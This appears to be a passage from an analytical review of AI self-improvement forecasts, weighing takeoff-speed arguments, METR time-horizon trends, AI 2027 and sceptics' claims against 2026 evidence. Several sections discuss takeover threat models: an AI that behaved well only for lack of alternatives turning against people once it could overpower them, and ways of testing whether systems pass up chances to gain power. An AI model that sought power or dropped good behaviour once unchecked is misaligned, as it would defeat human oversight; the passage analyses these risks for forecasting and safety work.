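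*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of this debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. The review partly reconciles the two arguments by noting that they assume different amounts of human supervision. Developers who keep correcting a system can extend its training to each new area it reaches, but a system that learns and acts mostly on its own doesn't get this correction. Recursive self-improvement would make AI more like the second kind of system if people stopped checking each generation.

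One commenter on the review is optimistic because capabilities have grown fairly smoothly, so developers can learn from each generation and fix what is missing. But the commenter warns that recursive self-improvement could undermine this argument, especially without people in the loop. Someone objects in reply that the absence of a sharp left turn so far doesn't show that there will never be one. That is right, but each generation that keeps its good behaviour in a new area is still some evidence against Soares's view.

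If the prediction is right, both kinds of forecast could fail, because capability would suddenly spread to new areas and alignment would not. Researchers could test the claim about alignment by measuring a model's ability and honesty on tasks unlike anything in its training. Soares's prediction would look more likely if ability repeatedly carried over to such tasks and honesty didn't, and less likely if both carried over equally well for several generations of models.

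### Before and after

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument that doesn't depend on a sudden jump. They argue that engineers can test their methods only before AI could overpower humanity, but the methods have to work afterward, when a serious failure would leave nobody to correct it. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't repair after launch. This restates the one-attempt argument from the earlier dispute as a problem of extrapolation.

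Capability could rise smoothly and still cross this line. But a small increase in capability usually causes only a small change in behaviour, so the argument also needs a reason why behaviour would change at this particular point. Bostrom would answer that a system that had always obeyed because it had no alternative would now have one. If its good behaviour didn't depend on a lack of alternatives, crossing the line would be much less dangerous.

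People may also have better tools by then. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes another central argument of the book. He hopes that people can control the motivations and options of increasingly powerful systems well enough to use their labour, which might help make later systems safe. This would make the final step smaller, though people would have to trust safety work done by AI systems they couldn't fully check.

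The before-and-after argument applies to forecasts of preservation, not of growth. No experiment beforehand can fully reproduce the situation afterwards, because researchers would have to give a system the power to overrule them. But they could give systems real but limited power in small, reversible steps. If a series of systems passed up genuine chances to gain more power, and didn't suspect they were being tested, that would weaken the argument.

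### The case for continuous progress

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the best-known case against a sudden jump. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would already transform the world. By the time the extremely intelligent one arrived, economies and armies would be using AI almost as good.

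Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff" and defines it by economic growth. World output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which is far faster than today and slow only compared with doubling in one year. People would see several years of this growth before the fastest part began.

Yudkowsky's side points out that humans came to dominate the planet quickly, in evolutionary terms, although their brains are similar to those of chimpanzees. A small change in design might therefore produce a huge change in results. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so it could miss a useful improvement for a long time. AI companies constantly look for useful improvements and would probably find the intermediate steps. This answer is weaker if some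 important ability has no useful intermediate version, so it depends partly on the dispute over emergent abilities.

Some past inventions suddenly put a technology far ahead of its previous trend. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for such cases. Grace (2020), reporting on 37 trends, counted ten events that each produced more than a century of progress at the old rate, and five that each produced between ten and a hundred years' worth. The ten include the first nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists another 53 events that were smaller or less certain.

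Large jumps therefore happen, but we can't use the study to estimate how often they happen in technology generally. The researchers started with about ninety suggested examples of possible discontinuities, many of them from people who answered questions online (AI Impacts, 2019). A random sample of technologies would probably contain fewer large jumps.

The definition also makes the study a poor guide to AI. A century's worth of progress is a far larger change in a technology that doubles every few months than in one that barely changes. If time horizons double every four months, even ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A sudden increase from 12 hours to 19 working weeks could change AI research completely, but AI Impacts wouldn't count it even as a moderate discontinuity, because it is only six doublings, or two years of progress at that rate.

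Continuous progress can also be too fast for people to learn much from it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a growth model in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes far better than people within another year. Progress in that forecast is continuous, but a two-year safety study would last for about half of the transition.

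If Christiano is right, forecasters will at least have recent data from systems only slightly weaker than the next ones. That data would help more with predicting capability growth than with predicting whether systems preserve their goals, because capability could rise smoothly while a bad goal goes undetected. A few years in which AI clearly accelerated economic growth, while people still did much of the work of improving it, would be good evidence for his view. If AI began to automate most of its own research while it still had little effect on the wider economy, a sudden change would become more plausible.

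## How forecasts of AI-driven acceleration have fared

Some forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 are now old enough to check. A forecast can be wrong about direction, by predicting a slowdown when progress speeds up, or only about the size of the change. Most of the forecasts based on observation got the direction right but underestimated the size.

### The seven-month trend

In early 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that the doubling time might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that this faster estimate was based on only six data points.

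According to Anthropic's figures, its best model could complete ninety-minute tasks in early 2025. The table shows the task horizon, in hours, projected from that starting point at each rate.

| | Claude Opus 4.6, 12 months later | Claude Mythos Preview, 14 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 4.9 | 6 |
| Doubling every four months | 12 | 17 |
| Measured | 12 | at least 16 |

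The seven-month trend was too low by a factor of about two and a half. It predicted twelve-hour tasks for November 2026, nine months after a model managed them. The Opus 4.6 result alone couldn't have settled which trend was right, because its wide error bar extends down to 5 hours, which fits the slower, seven-month trend. The Mythos Preview result makes the slower trend much harder to defend.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends both trends to 2030. At the faster rate, AI would be able to do a month of programming work (167 hours) by the end of 2027, provided the work needed little background knowledge. If the time horizon doubled every four months from Opus 4.6's twelve hours, it would reach 167 hours around May 2027, so even the faster forecast may be slightly too slow.

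*METR Time Horizons* also predicts that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning is plausible, since a company can multiply that share quickly only while it is small. But neither Epoch's index nor OpenAI's showed a clear slowdown by November 2026.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a less specific prediction in May 2026, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. A baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't keep growing at that rate, and Marcus expects AI's doublings to end too, perhaps because energy or chips run short. He is almost certainly right that they will end eventually, but he gives no date, so we can't use his prediction to judge whether to expect two more doublings or ten.

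### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a more detailed forecast in 2025, a scenario called *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI starts 2027 doing research tasks under human direction, moves on to open-ended research of its own, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow. These events are all still in the future, but we can already compare the pace of research leading up to them with the forecast.

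After METR reported on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared AI-driven acceleration with the *AI 2027* scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo and others in the group had helped write the scenario. The group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They called this "very unexpected".

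By August 2026, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, was less confident in the scenario's dates. He gave a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, everyone in the group thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down.

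The scenario has therefore done well so far on the pace of research, but this is a self-assessment based on METR's estimate for a single company. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.24, and the world might be behind the scenario instead of ahead.

### A larger speed-up than specialists expected

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR is right about the pace of progress and AI's share of the acceleration, AI added about 80% to that pace, roughly three to five times the 15% to 30% Greenblatt expected. His upper figure is still within the range that METR wouldn't find surprising.

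In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April, Greenblatt had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some programming tasks that take people years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. Claude Opus 4.8's failures in the shadow evaluations, where it had no reliable score to work with, suggest that he was right to limit the prediction this way.

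METR's own staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, and Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, hadn't expected one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimated speedup of at least 1.5 times.

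These forecasters did not reach their views independently. Cotra, for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help with her post about METR's report. They are also all checking their expectations against that same report, and most of its best evidence is secret. If METR's estimate is too high, that one error will have made all of them look too cautious.

"Speed-up" can also refer to different measurements. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, defines progress as growth in "effective compute", which is how many times more computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model using the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. Doubling both computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms counts as a fourfold gain. METR's main measurement at Anthropic used points on a capability index, so comparing it with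 a forecast of effective compute requires a conversion that may be wrong.

Anthropic overestimated how much AI would have to raise staff productivity to double the company's pace of progress. When staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, the company estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fortyfold acceleration of labour would much more than double the pace. By October, staff reported only a twelvefold gain, yet METR estimated that the pace had doubled. If staff were exaggerating, Anthropic's estimate was even further off, although AI probably didn't cause the whole doubling.

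Anthropic may have made the opposite error about how soon AI would become extremely capable. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons to doubt this. The forecast period has only just begun, but in October 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were still mainly assistants.

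### What AI researchers expected

People who build AI know what is holding the work back, so their forecasts might be better than trend lines. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

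The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Participants discussed how they expected AI to speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and what would show that one was coming. They also compared their expectations with *AI 2027* and discussed whether companies would release models that could do research, what the risks were, and whether governments should set limits.

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, though one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Some of the more sceptical participants replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. One participant described the opposite pressure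 on academics, saying that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being thought a crackpot.

Events since then fit the company researchers' view of the pace better, but they don't refute the academics, who mostly doubted full automation. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. The results of the shadow evaluations fit that expectation well. Eleven participants named computing power as a possible constraint and five named data, but METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that either would stop progress in the following year.

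Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected them to release the models publicly. Anthropic's unreleased models fit the first prediction so far, although the company had only recently finished training them.

Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. We therefore can't infer from the proportions what AI researchers in general believed. The reasons participants gave are more useful, because others can check them against later evidence.

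The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys larger panels of experts, also compared its panel's forecasts with events. It concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. As with time horizons, this comparison is stronger evidence about test scores than about how quickly AI will automate research.

### The case that nothing had happened

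Some sceptics made the stronger claim that there was no sign of feedback at all. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that in the sixty years since Good's paper, nobody had observed an intelligence explosion or any of the steps leading to one. He made four main claims about self-improvement:

- Every experiment designed to test it had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off.
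- People, not models, had come up with every major new design.
- Progress had followed smooth trends, with no point where it began to accelerate.
- Research was getting more expensive while the gains got smaller.

The claim about experiments was wrong when he made it. Earlier that year, the Darwin Gödel Machine had more than doubled its score over 80 rounds.

His graph of smooth progress shows calculated improvement, not measured results from successive models. He used a known formula to convert the growth in training computation into the expected reduction in a model's prediction errors. The line had to come out straight because computation had grown steadily. The graph would have looked the same even if AI had been discovering much better algorithms. Epoch's later comparison of actual scores found an acceleration in 2024, which contradicts the claim that the pace didn't change, whether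 or not feedback caused it.

As evidence of rising costs, El Louadi compared annual research spending, which grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The annual gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any such test have to shrink as scores approach 100%. He also assumed that an intelligence explosion would make each improvement cheaper, but the growth model doesn't require this.

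His claim that people supply the ideas has held up better. Nearly a year after he wrote, OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. No known system has yet improved itself autonomously for long without reaching a limit. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence that AI is helping people improve AI faster, which is a much weaker claim than Good's.

### The single program that improves itself

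Early theorists correctly predicted that AI would eventually help improve AI, but they pictured a single program rewriting itself. So far, companies have instead relied on enormous amounts of computing power, months of training and large numbers of people.

The predicted speed is harder to score. Yudkowsky's range of seconds to years would fit almost any outcome, and Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks is untested. More recent theory describes the present process better. METR's findings are consistent with Forethought's 2025 argument that more efficient algorithms might overcome limits on computing power and training time, but the findings come from a company where people still direct the research.

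Defenders of the single-program picture can reply that it describes what happens after AI no longer needs human researchers, and that no system has reached that stage. El Louadi thinks sixty years without an explosion should still make us more sceptical. How much more depends on how likely an explosion was to have happened by now if the theory were true. If someone gives the theory a 50% chance of being true, and thinks that even then an explosion had only a 5% chance of happening by 2025, its absence should lower their confidence only to about 49%.

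For the same reason, the recent acceleration gives the theory only limited support. Davidson treats METR's report as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. For a fair test, the theory's defenders would need to say in advance which stage they mean. If they chose the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, and progress afterwards still depended on months-long training runs and new chips, the theory would have failed.

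### How far ahead the forecasts were useful

Small errors in a growth rate become large errors in a forecast. After one year, doubling every four months gives a horizon about 2.4 times as long as doubling every seven months. The difference grows to about sixfold after two years and more than fourteenfold after three. So far, extending the horizon trend a year ahead has predicted the right direction and come within a factor of about three of the actual result. The faster trend was much more accurate, but someone using it in early 2025 would have had to trust six data points more than six years of history.

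Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research did worse, even for periods of less than a year. Greenblatt and METR's staff had far less past data to extend, because AI had only recently begun to have a large effect. An acceleration also makes nearly every forecast based on older trends too low, so these errors don't prove that the same forecasters will be too cautious next time. Someone who corrected for the errors of 2026 by expecting the pace to double again could be wrong about the direction as well as the size of the change if a bottleneck appeared in 2027.
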